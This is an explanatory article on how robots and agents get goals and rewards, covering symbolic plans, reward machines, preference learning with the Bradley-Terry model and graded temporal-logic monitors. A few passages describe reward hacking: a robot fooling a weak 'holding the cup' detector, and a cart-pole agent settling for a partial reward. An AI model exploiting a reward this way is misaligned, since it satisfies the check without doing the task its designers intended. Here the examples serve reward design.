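# Symbolic goals and rewards learned from human preferences in robot and agent skill learning

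## Two ways of telling a learning agent what to do

In reinforcement learning, a robot or software agent learns a skill by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. This works only if somebody supplies the score. A person who wants a particular behaviour can do so in two main ways. They can write the goal in symbols or logic, or they can watch pairs of short recordings of the agent, pick the better one each time, and have a program work out a scoring rule that fits their choices. Symbolic goals are exact and easy to state, but they miss much of what people care about in a movement. Comparisons capture more of it, but they take longer and produce a rule that is hard to inspect.

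*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a two-legged household robot whose users want it to walk naturally and, at night when people are sleeping, to walk more softly and take smaller steps. The robot also has to get to places, and a true-or-false statement such as "the robot is in the kitchen" fully specifies that goal. The way it should walk is harder to specify. Almost anyone can watch two clips of the robot and pick the more natural walk, but very few people could write down what makes it more natural.

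### States, skills and rewards

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the walking robot, it might list the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the torso and which feet touch the floor. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as setting a target angle for each joint. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions, from one stretch of behaviour. A short trajectory shown to a person is called a *clip*.

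A *reward function* gives a number to each step, and the agent learns to maximise the total, called the return. Many systems discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below one, making the return the sum of γᵗrₜ over the steps t. A *skill* is a learned way of doing one short task. Guan and colleagues give taking a step, picking up an object and changing lane as examples, and formally treat a skill as a policy for a task that ends in a final state or after a fixed number of steps.

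Engineers usually write the reward function by hand. For a simulated humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of test tasks, it combines factors such as moving speed and control force. An agent that maximises this reward learns to run at the required speed, but Guan and colleagues point out that it runs unnaturally. The usual remedy is to add terms. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a humanoid walking reward with 17 weighted terms. One rewards a chosen stride length. Another, "soft landing", multiplies the total force on the feet at touchdown by −0.001. Engineers can therefore express "softly" and "smaller steps" in a formula if they know which forces to measure and are willing to tune their weight against sixteen others.

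Designing rewards has also become less work. Rewards for humanoid robots often had 20 or more terms, but Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used fewer than ten and obtained robust, natural walking after 15 minutes of training on one graphics card. They add that they did not aim to enforce a particular style. A reasonable walk is now easy to specify, but someone still has to judge what kind of walk suits a particular household at midnight.

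An agent can also learn by imitation. *A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs* (2025) gives a robot a small reward for matching a recorded human walk. Staying upright earns 5.0 per step, while no single imitation term has a weight above 0.1. This method requires a recording of the desired motion, which most owners don't have. Guan and colleagues note that steering a robot through a demonstration takes equipment and expertise that ordinary users lack.

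### Goals written as facts

The symbolic approach is much older than these rewards. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a problem solver that represents the world as a collection of logical formulas. It searches for a sequence of actions, called operators, that changes the initial collection into one from which it can prove the goal formula. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning researchers worked on the same simple formulation for many years, often using the STRIPS representation.

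The building block is the *predicate*, a named condition that is true or false of a state. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For the robot in the hall, with the kitchen door shut, two actions are enough:

| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Robot in hall; door closed | Door open | Door closed |
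| Go to the kitchen | Robot in hall; door open | Robot in kitchen | Robot in hall |

A *symbolic goal* is a task description built from predicates. For example, the goal might be the single fact "robot in kitchen". A planner can work backwards from that fact. Only going to the kitchen makes it true, going there requires an open door, and the robot can open the door immediately. The plan is to open the door and then go to the kitchen.

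The owner of a robot can read and check a symbolic goal, and can change its destination from "kitchen" to "bedroom" by editing one word, without collecting new data. But a robot that reaches the destination noisily at three in the morning satisfies the goal as well as one that gets there quietly. Later formalisms such as reward machines can describe the order of events as well as the end state, but they too work only with predicates that someone has defined.

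### From a word to a movement

People often conflate three problems in turning a symbol into a working skill. The person has to say what they want. Someone has to ground each symbol, which means linking it to the sensor readings and movements that make it true or false. And the agent has to find movements that achieve the goal.

Owners of aibo, Sony's robot dog, complained that it walked too loudly. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in a simulator to try to make it walk more quietly. The owners needed only one word, "quiet", to say what they wanted.

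Grounding it took research because the team needed a quantity that the physics simulator could compute. They borrowed one from biomechanics, the speed at which a foot hits the ground, since part of the impact energy turns into sound. They also added smaller penalties on the acceleration of the joints and the angular acceleration of the body, because they had noticed that sudden changes in both often followed a loud step.

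Even with the word grounded, the robot did not learn to walk quietly at first. Training either failed to settle or produced a robot that stood still. Standing still did not earn the highest possible score, because the reward also depended on following speed commands, but the search for a policy got stuck there. The team then split training into two stages. In the first, the penalties were low and the robot learned to walk. Once it followed commands well enough, the team raised the penalty on foot speed fivefold and doubled the other two.

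In simulation, the average foot speed at contact was 0.123 metres per second, against 0.417 for a policy trained without these measures. On the real robot, a microphone in the head recorded less noise from the quiet policy than from that policy or either of Sony's own controllers. The quiet policy was also the worst at climbing slopes and failed on a slight incline, which the goal of walking quietly did not rule out.

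Comparisons spare a person the first difficulty and much of the second, because someone can prefer one clip to another without naming or measuring the difference. The agent must still search for a movement, though, and it can get stuck on a reward learned from choices just as aibo did.

### A reward fitted to choices

In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, a person compares two trajectories, and the result, called a *preference label*, becomes training data for a reward function. The agent then trains on that function as it would on a hand-written one. When the learner is a language model, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

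What connects a choice to a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Write R(τ) for the total reward of trajectory τ. The probability that a person prefers τ¹ to τ² is then

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau^1)}}{e^{R(\tau^1)} + e^{R(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau^1) - R(\tau^2))}}$$

Suppose the current reward function gives a soft walk a return of 3 and a heavy one a return of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the owner prefers the soft walk is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore rescales the learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them. The paper compares this preference model to Elo ratings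 in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training needs a measure of how badly a prediction missed. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 if the person chose τ¹ and y = 0 if they chose τ², it is

$$L = -\left[\, y \ln P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) + (1-y) \ln\left(1 - P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2)\right) \right]$$

The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the owner picks the soft walk, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the owner picks the heavy one. The training program adjusts the reward function, usually a neural network, to lower the sum of these losses over all the labels. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is 0.27 in size when the answer agrees with the prediction and 0.73 when it does not, so an unexpected answer moves the two returns nearly three times as strongly.

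When a person finds two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues count the label as half a vote for each, which gives a loss of about 0.81 in this example and pulls the two returns together. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired rater sometimes presses the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the predicted probability of 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95, so one careless answer cannot produce an enormous loss.

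Two papers from 2026 still build on the formula: *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. The second does so even though it describes binary preferences as ambiguous and noisy in practice.

### Why one answer carries at most one bit

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, give the general rule that a label naming one of N categories carries at most log₂ N bits on average. A choice between two clips has N = 2, so it carries at most one bit on average. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, illustrate such a choice with two recordings of a car at an intersection, one speeding up and one slowing down. The recordings may hold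 thousands of numbers, but the person's answer only picks one of the two.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as softness and step size, only the weights have to be learned. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that each error-free comparison of two trajectories rules out every set of weights that would have ranked them the other way. The sets of weights consistent with all the answers so far form the feasible set. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so at best it halves the feasible set. Starting from 1,024 equally likely candidates, a system needs at least ten error-free answers to isolate one.

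Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and most carry less. If the system already gives the soft walk a 0.73 chance of being preferred, the reply can carry no more than about 0.84 bits. Bıyık and colleagues explain that a program that tries to ask only questions whose answers it can't predict tends to pick pairs of nearly identical trajectories. The person's choice between them is close to random, so it reveals almost nothing about the reward. Choosing the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the reward avoids this problem, and people also find those questions easier.

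More answers do not always help either. Hwang and colleagues imagine a robot arm that should learn to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward based on colour fits these labels perfectly, but it then favours a small red box over a large blue one. A thousand more labels of the same kind would not correct this. The walking robot would have the same problem if all the soft walks in the recordings were also slow.

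### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The usual explanation for why a person can judge a walk but not describe it comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) observed that people who ride a bicycle or swim generally cannot tell how they keep their balance or stay afloat, and may even hold a wrong theory of it while doing it. Similarly, we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Knowledge that people use and recognise but cannot fully put into words is called *tacit*, as opposed to *explicit* knowledge, which they can state as rules, facts or instructions.

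Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer a curve towards the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to v²/α. He argued that knowing this formula by heart is not enough to keep a rider upright. He also saw no sharp division between explicit and tacit knowledge. A learner driver who has memorised the manual still has to connect its words to the pedals, and in that sense, he thought, all explicit knowledge rests on tacit skill. Roboticists would recognise the driving example as a description of grounding.

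A rider cannot use the bicycle formula, but a controller with a tilt sensor could calculate the radius many times a second. An engineer studying a skill from outside may be able to work out what is tacit for the person who has it, which is roughly what happened with aibo's footsteps. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, Piore describes watching factory workers take over new machines from the engineers who had designed them, understand the work in their own way and struggle to put that understanding into words. Piore calls it a puzzle whether such knowledge could ever be codified. Whatever the answer, "walks naturally" is in practice tacit today for the owner of a household robot, who can judge it but cannot specify it in writing.

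Guan and colleagues match symbols to explicit tasks and comparisons to tacit ones, but they add that most real wishes fall somewhere in between. For example, the owner who could not define a gait can still ask for smaller steps.

### The dispute over explicit knowledge

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who also co-wrote the household-robot paper, argued in a 2021 essay that machines should accept the knowledge people can state instead of learning everything from examples. The essay, *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*, appeared in Communications of the ACM. Kambhampati writes that learning from data had its great successes in tasks such as recognising faces and speech, where nobody could have written the rules, and that researchers then applied it to tasks whose rules people already know. One team had a system learn Rubik's Cube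 from billions of examples, although its rules are simple. He also describes companies turning their operating procedures into data so that a model can learn them from it, though he admits that his evidence for this is anecdotal. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told how the firm works and insists on finding out by observation.

A larger complaint than waste is that a system that shares no concepts with the people around it is hard to question or correct. Kambhampati cites a commercially approved detector for melanoma, a skin cancer. Surgical ink next to harmless moles could mislead the detector, and a physician had no way to tell it to ignore the ink.

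Kambhampati attributes the opposing view to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and summarises it as the belief that learning is the only true way. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton did contrast learning with what he teasingly called "intelligent design", in which a programmer works out the solution and tells the computer what to do. He also called his two camps caricatures and granted that someone has to program the learning algorithm. But he clearly thought learning had won, and the evidence was strong. In 2012, established systems for recognising objects in photographs had levelled off at an error rate of about 25%. A neural network built by two of his students had an error rate of 16%, and by 2015 such networks had reached 5%.

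Hinton's best example against Kambhampati is machine translation, because its inputs and outputs are symbols and linguists had plenty of explicit knowledge of grammar to offer. Networks that started with no grammar learned it from text and translated better. Bengio and colleagues attribute this advantage to the fact that networks store concepts as long lists of numbers. If "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have similar lists, what the network learns about one carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule. In an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, Hinton also argued from biology that learning had to be the right approach because nobody programmed people.

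Kambhampati anticipated a version of that argument, that human brains are neural networks and eventually developed explicit language, so purely learned systems might too. He answered "Perhaps", but said they were far from it. His reply is now outdated, since learned models routinely take written instructions. Hinton's concession in the same lecture that neural networks could not yet explain reasoning is outdated too.

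One difference between the two men's examples still matters. Grammar describes a practice that no one designed, and a model trained on enough text can capture it better than a grammarian can. But when an owner says "the kitchen", no amount of data could show that the owner is wrong about which room they meant. Hinton's evidence is relevant to how an agent should represent the world and solve problems in it. It gives little reason to make people convey through hundreds of comparisons something they can say in three words. Kambhampati conceded that nobody had a fully principled way to combine stated knowledge with learning, and that what people state may be only a starting point for learning to refine.

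*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) makes a narrower claim that avoids most of this quarrel. The team leaves open whether AI systems need symbols for their own reasoning, but argues that people do, and so a system should offer a symbolic interface whatever it uses inside. The symbols must already mean something to its users, because abstractions that a machine forms for its own efficiency may match no human concept. Without such an interface, people and machines can only exchange raw recordings, which the team expects to place an intolerable load on the human. Comparing clips can in theory convey any preference, they write, but for explicit matters it is "wildly cumbersome". This is a position paper with case studies from the group's own systems, and it does not measure that load. The claim is plausible for an instruction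 such as "go to the kitchen", which would take many video clips to convey.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge the interface's drawbacks. Someone has to collect the vocabulary and train detectors for each concept, and the resulting grounding will be "noisy at best". For example, a detector may report that the robot is in the kitchen when it is standing on the threshold. The vocabulary will also have gaps, and a system may miss them and interpret a request using the concepts it already has when it should ask for a new one. A robot with a symbol for speed but none for softness could respond to "walk more softly" by slowing down but still stamping.

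## A task written in symbols: plan models and reward machines

A symbolic goal helps a learning robot only if it is roughly right, and people leave things out when they write one. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, studied how much a reinforcement learner can gain from a task description that is incomplete and partly wrong. In their running example, a simulated household robot must pick up the right key, recharge at a dock and then open a locked door to reach a spot behind it.

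A user could help by writing a small planning model in the style of STRIPS. In one hypothetical example, the user makes three mistakes. The user forgets that the house has several keys and that only the red one fits, and does not know that the robot's battery will run out on the way. The user also writes that after the robot goes through the door, it is in the final room and the door is still ajar. In fact, the door closes behind it. Earlier systems that combined plans with learning trained one policy for each action in the model. Such a system would never learn to go through the door, because the result the user specified for that action is impossible.

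Guan and colleagues require much less of the model. The goal fact must be true only in states that achieve the goal, and at least one real route to the goal must make the facts true in an order that fits some plan in the model. The model's actions need not match anything the robot can do. However, the system needs a function that determines whether each fact holds in a given state, and the paper assumes that this function is already available.

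### Subgoals from a faulty model

The system first extracts *landmarks*, facts that every valid plan in the model makes true at some point. Some plans in a faulty model are impossible in reality, and the system cannot identify them. But every plan includes the landmarks, so any of these plans that would work in reality includes them too. This also applies to the order of two landmarks if every plan shares it.

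In the more detailed of the two household models that the team tested, the user knows about the charging dock but thinks that any key will work. Reaching the destination requires being in the final room, and entering that room requires an open door and a charged battery. According to the user, both of those require a key. The landmarks are therefore "has key", then "door open" and "charged" in either order, then "in final room", then "at destination". "Door ajar" is not a landmark because, apart from the goal itself, the system keeps only facts that some action needs as a precondition, and no action needs the door to be ajar. The user's mistake about the door therefore does no harm.

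### Several skills for each subgoal

Each landmark becomes a subgoal, and the obvious next step would be to train one skill to achieve it. The trouble is that the quickest way to make "has key" true is to take the nearest key, which is the wrong one. Holding the wrong key and holding the right key are different states, but the model has no symbol for the difference. The system therefore trains several skills for each subgoal and rewards them for ending in different states. While it trains skill z for the fact f, the reward in state s is

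$$R_f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \ln p(z \mid s) & \text{if } f \text{ is true in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here p(z | s) is the probability that the robot was using skill z, given that it ended in s. The system estimates this by counting how often each skill has ended there. The weight α is positive, and the system clips the second term so that it stays above −1.

Suppose two skills for "has key" both always fetch the nearest key. The end state doesn't show which skill was running, so p is 1/2. With α = 0.5, each skill earns a reward of 1 + 0.5 × ln 0.5, or about 0.65. If one learns to fetch the red key, the end state identifies the skill, p rises to 1, and both earn the full 1. Even a skill that duplicates another earns more than one that fails, so reaching the subgoal always takes priority over variety. Nobody has to know in advance how many skills a subgoal needs.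 The system can start with a few and add more until it reaches a set limit or stops finding new end states.

A higher-level learner, the *meta-controller*, then picks one skill for each subgoal in turn. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each possible choice. Its state is the list of skills used so far. Its basic reward is 1 for reaching the final goal, though in practice the team also added a bonus for each subgoal reached. It chooses at random at first and gradually shifts to the choices with the highest estimates. Sequences that begin with the wrong key end at a locked door, so their estimates stay low, and the meta-controller learns to choose the skill that fetches the red key. The meta-controller trains alongside the skills, and each skill starts from the states in which the previous one ended.

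### What the method solved

The team tested the method in three game-like worlds, with two different models for the household.

| World | What the task really requires | What the symbolic model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Household, detailed model | Red key, charged battery, open door | Any key fits; the door stays ajar |
| Household, short model | The same | No mention of keys, a lock or a battery; the door stays ajar |
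| MineCraft | Several pieces of wood to build a ladder | One piece is enough |
| Mario | Two keys from the floor below; the ladder breaks after one use and a tube leads only down | No tube, no hidden second key, an unbreakable ladder |

Over ten random seeds, the method solved every task with a high success rate, and all four baselines failed. The most informative baseline had the same subgoals and meta-controller but only one skill per subgoal. It took the nearest key, brought one piece of wood to the workshop and climbed down the ladder, which then broke. Of the other three, one followed the model's actions literally, one gave an ordinary learner a bonus for each landmark, and one rewarded the learner only at the goal. In a version of Mario where the learner saw images, the method succeeded in 90% of attempts. With complete and correct models, it reached 100%, but so did the single-skill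 baseline and the one that followed the model's actions literally.

The comparison shows that variety can make up for missing symbols, but not how often real users would benefit. Guan and colleagues designed each fault so that the shortest route to a subgoal leads to a dead end, which a learner with one skill per subgoal cannot escape. A real user might also write a model in which no plan matches any real route, and then the guarantees no longer hold. The reward for variety also counts every difference between states, even irrelevant ones. A robot in a cluttered house could learn twenty ways of fetching the same key that differ only in where it leaves a chair, and the team acknowledges that such irrelevant features could make the method very inefficient.

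### A machine that pays for progress

A plan model gives the learner information about the task, while a reward machine defines the reward itself. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) notes that programmers write reward functions but then hide them from the agent, which can only query them for a number. If the agent could see how the reward was built, for instance that a task has two stages, it could use this to learn faster.

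A reward machine has a small number of internal states that record how far the task has progressed. At each step it reads which predicates are true, moves to its next state and pays out a reward. In its simple form, given a set of predicates P, a reward machine is a tuple

$$\mathcal{R} = \langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle, \qquad \delta_u : U \times 2^{P} \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{P} \to \mathbb{R}$$

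U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is a set of terminal states that end the episode. The set 2ᴾ contains every combination of predicates that could be true at once. The function δᵤ gives the next machine state, and δᵣ gives the reward. In the general form, each machine state supplies a reward function instead of a single number.

The machine also needs a *labelling function*, L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ, which grounds the predicates in the world. It takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the predicates that are now true.

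Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup and carry it to the sink without crossing the carpet. The predicates "holding the cup", "at the sink" and "on the carpet" are enough to describe this task. The reward machine has two ordinary states, u₀ for "no cup yet" and u₁ for "carrying the cup", and two terminal states, "done" and "failed".

| Machine state | Condition | Next state | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
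| u₀ | On the carpet | Failed | 0 |
| u₀ | Holding the cup, not on the carpet | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | On the carpet | Failed | 0 |
| u₁ | Holding the cup, at the sink, not on the carpet | Done | 1 |
| u₁ | Not holding the cup, not on the carpet | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | Holding the cup, neither at the sink nor on the carpet | u₁ | 0 |

If the robot drops the cup on the way, the machine goes back to u₀ and the robot has to pick it up again. The next table shows two runs that differ only in their route to the sink.

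| Run | What the robot does | True predicates | Machine state | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Walks to the table | None | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| | Lifts the cup | Holding the cup | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | Walks around the carpet | Holding the cup | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| | Reaches the sink | Holding the cup, at the sink | u₁ → done | 1 |
| Failed | Walks to the table | None | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| | Lifts the cup | Holding the cup | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
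| | Cuts across the carpet | Holding the cup, on the carpet | u₁ → failed | 0 |

The successful run earns 1 in total and the failed run earns 0.

The robot could almost do this task without the machine's memory, because it can sense whether it is holding the cup. It needs the memory if it has to rinse the cup and put it back on the table. A cup on the table may look the same before and after rinsing, and a reward that depended only on the present scene would then be the same in both cases. The agent therefore learns a policy that takes both the state of the world and the state of the machine as input. Reward machines can describe sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions, but they have only finitely many states, so they cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many cups the robot has washed since it was switched on.

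### Three problems with the cup machine

The table of transitions takes a few minutes to write, but someone also has to supply a detector for "holding the cup". If the detector checks only that the gripper has closed near the cup, the robot can earn the reward by closing its gripper beside the cup and walking to the sink empty-handed. That would be reward hacking, even though the reward machine itself contains no mistake. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the labelling function is given. In their main example, a robot on a grid fetches coffee for an office without stepping on any decorations, and the function only has to look up which square the robot is on.

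The reward is also sparse. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, so it will hardly ever lift a cup, avoid the carpet and reach the sink in the same attempt. Until it does, every attempt gets a reward of 0, whether the robot crossed the carpet or never moved.

Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this problem by having the agent work out, after each step, what the machine would have done from each of its other states, and learn from those cases too. If the coffee robot wanders into the office without coffee, it still learns how to deliver coffee once it has some. This helps less with the cup. In the coffee world, only the machine records whether the robot has coffee, but a robot at the sink with an empty gripper is visibly not carrying the cup, so being there teaches it little about delivering one.

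They can also reward the agent for progress through the machine. Each machine state has a potential Φ, and each step from u to u′ adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward. Suppose the potential is 0.81 in u₀ and 0.9 in u₁, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the cup then adds 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81, or about 0.08, and dropping it subtracts about 0.10, so the robot can't gain by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. Extra rewards of this form don't change the best policy. But they still don't guide the robot to the cup, because the machine stays in u₀ until the robot lifts it.

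Another method trains a separate policy for each transition between states of the reward machine. This can be fast, but each policy optimizes only its own step, which is the same problem as with the robot that took the nearest key. The coffee robot learns to go to the nearest coffee machine even when using another one would make the whole trip shorter.

The reward still doesn't depend on how the robot handles the cup. One robot may carry it level and set it down gently, while another swings it by the handle and bangs it against the sink. If both avoid the carpet, both receive a reward of 1. Discounting can even give the rougher robot a higher return if it is faster. With γ = 0.99, a delivery at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and one at step 100 about 0.37. An engineer could add a predicate such as "cup tilted more than 20 degrees", but only after working out that tilt matters and finding a way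 to measure it.

### Learning the detectors

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) replaces hand-written detectors with learned ones. A neural network learns to predict which predicates are true from a fixed set of trajectories in which every state is labelled with its true predicates. Its predictions then serve as input to any reward machine that uses the same predicates, so the agent can compute its own reward for a new task and practise without an outside one.

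The same data also helps when rewards are sparse. For each predicate, the system learns to estimate how close the agent is to making it true and how close it is to making it false. It combines these estimates according to the logic of the task, taking the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". With n predicates, it has to learn only 2n estimates to build a progress signal for any reward machine. In the cup example, the robot would get a small reward for moving its gripper towards the cup, long before it lifted the cup.

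In a grid world of coloured shapes, the team used 5,000 trajectories of random movement. In DrawerWorld, a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, they recorded 350 trajectories by steering the arm by hand. None of those recordings involved deliberately handling more than one box, yet the agent learned to pick up all three in a given order. On a task that required holding up the red box for as long as possible, it scored an average of 1,538, while the best recording scored 736. On another, it had to find the green box, which could be in a closed drawer, and lift it, and it succeeded about 61% of the time. Without the progress signal, the agent scored zero on all three robot tasks, and it did no better when it received extra rewards only for moving between states of the reward machine.

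One baseline learned to predict the reward for each whole task directly from the same recordings. In DrawerWorld, it gave high scores to behaviour that earned almost no reward under the true labels. Learning the meaning of each predicate separately avoided this and let the agent combine predicates in ways that did not appear in the recordings.

The grounding still depends on the labels, which a hand-written function produced in these experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that people could label the states instead, but they did not test this. The rule for "and" can also report good progress towards two conditions that cannot both be true. The grounding doesn't change what the machine rewards, so the arm gets the same reward whether it lifts a box gently or roughly.

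*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) removes most of the labelling by showing images of the scene to a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, and using its answers as the labels. Because the answers can be wrong, the system keeps a probability for each machine state and updates these probabilities using the model's known error rates and facts about the world. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, one mistaken report of an open drawer will not lead the system to treat the task as finished.

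On all 12 tasks, this method worked better than asking the same kind of model to judge progress or success on the whole task. A simulated robot put a cube into a drawer in 87% of attempts, compared with 6% for the best alternative. Labelling errors greatly reduced success on one task, in which the robot had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. It succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with true ones, because the model was poor at recognising when the drawer and window were closed. A language model also wrote reward machines from plain descriptions, and 114 out of 120 were equivalent to an expert's, although the policies in the main experiments were trained with the expert versions. The system still needs a small set of labelled trajectories to measure the labelling model's error rates.

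*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses an even harder version of the problem, in which both the reward machine and its labelling function are unknown.

### Writing detectors as formulas

When a robot already has reliable measurements, it may not need learned detectors. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) use a temporal logic, which is a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "eventually" and "until". In most such logics, the basic statements are true-or-false symbols, and someone has to program a detector for each. In this one, the basic statements can be formulas about measured quantities. In the paper's warehouse example, a robot has found the right object if the robot is within a distance r of the object, and the object has identity code H123 and a weight below 10. A general-purpose solver checks the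 formula at each step, and the system automatically converts the whole specification into a reward machine.

"Holding the cup" could then become "the gripper is within 3 centimetres of the cup, and the cup is at least 5 centimetres above the table". A user could change either number without editing code. But the robot must already have the cup's coordinates, which a camera image does not contain.

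The rewards remain sparse, so the team combined the imagined machine states of Toro Icarte and colleagues with *hindsight experience replay*. After a failed attempt, this technique treats the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal, so the agent has a success to learn from. The team tested the combination on a simulated car manoeuvring in a car park, with 20 runs for each task. It was the best method or close to it on every task, and on one of the hardest it was the only one that learned to succeed. Each formula is still either satisfied or not, so a car that stops just inside the target circle does as well as one that stops in the centre.

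### Degrees instead of yes or no

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, give each predicate a value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "not" subtracts the value from 1. "Eventually" takes the highest value over time, and "always" takes the lowest. Their program turns a formula into a monitor that updates these values at every step and gives the agent a reward based on them, so the agent gets feedback before it fully satisfies the formula.

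One of their tests was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They define "balanced" as 1 when the pole is vertical, falling steadily to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, or about 12 degrees. The cup could have a similar predicate, "level", that falls from 1 to 0 as the tilt grows from 0 to 30 degrees. If the cup tilts by 3, 6 and then 15 degrees, the values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and "always level" comes to 0.5. A steadier robot would score higher, so this reward can reflect how the robot does the task as well as whether it succeeds, but only if someone has included a predicate for tilt.

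Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors, true-or-false monitors and the hand-written rewards that came with 12 standard test environments. They measured how much of the task the agent had completed by the end of each episode, averaged over training.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
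| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Cart-pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake (a small grid) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor had a higher average than the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments. Frozen Lake was the exception, although the paper states that graded monitors consistently match or beat true-or-false ones. Adalat and Belardinelli note that distance can mislead an agent on a grid with obstacles, where the square closest to the goal may be a dead end. The hand-written reward still had the highest average in nine environments.

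Grading therefore makes rewards less sparse but grounding harder, because somebody has to decide how good each state is as well as whether it meets a condition. In these experiments the researchers wrote every scale themselves, and the agent will follow a scale even if it is poorly chosen.

### Rules about stretches of behaviour

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, allow the conditions on a reward machine's transitions to be formulas in signal temporal logic. These formulas specify how measured quantities must behave over time, so a transition can depend on what has happened over a period rather than at a single step. For example, a single predicate can express "too close to the car in front", and a formula can add "for ten steps in a row".

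The team first had an agent find a key and open a door on a grid. On the largest grid, 12 squares by 12, the agent with the machine earned an average reward of 0.98 over five training runs. The same learning algorithm averaged 0.20 when it was rewarded only for opening the door. On the 7-by-7 grid both averaged 0.97, which suggests that the machine's intermediate stages matter most when an agent is unlikely to find the goal by chance.

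Their cart-pole task shows how a staged reward can go wrong. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there without dropping the pole. The reward machine gave 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some trained agents stayed on the left and received 2 per step for the rest of the episode, totalling around 800. The researchers then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. After this change, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000. The fix worked because the unwanted behaviour was easy to describe once the researchers had seen it.

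Their last test was a simulated motorway, where the rules did cover how the car drove. The reward machine rewarded speed and penalised the car for following too closely or staying out of the right-hand lane for ten steps. Changing the lane penalty changed how often the trained car settled in the right-hand lane. The formulas define tailgating and lane-keeping precisely, but the researchers still had to choose by hand how much weight to give each against speed.

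## An experiment on how well non-experts write goals and rewards

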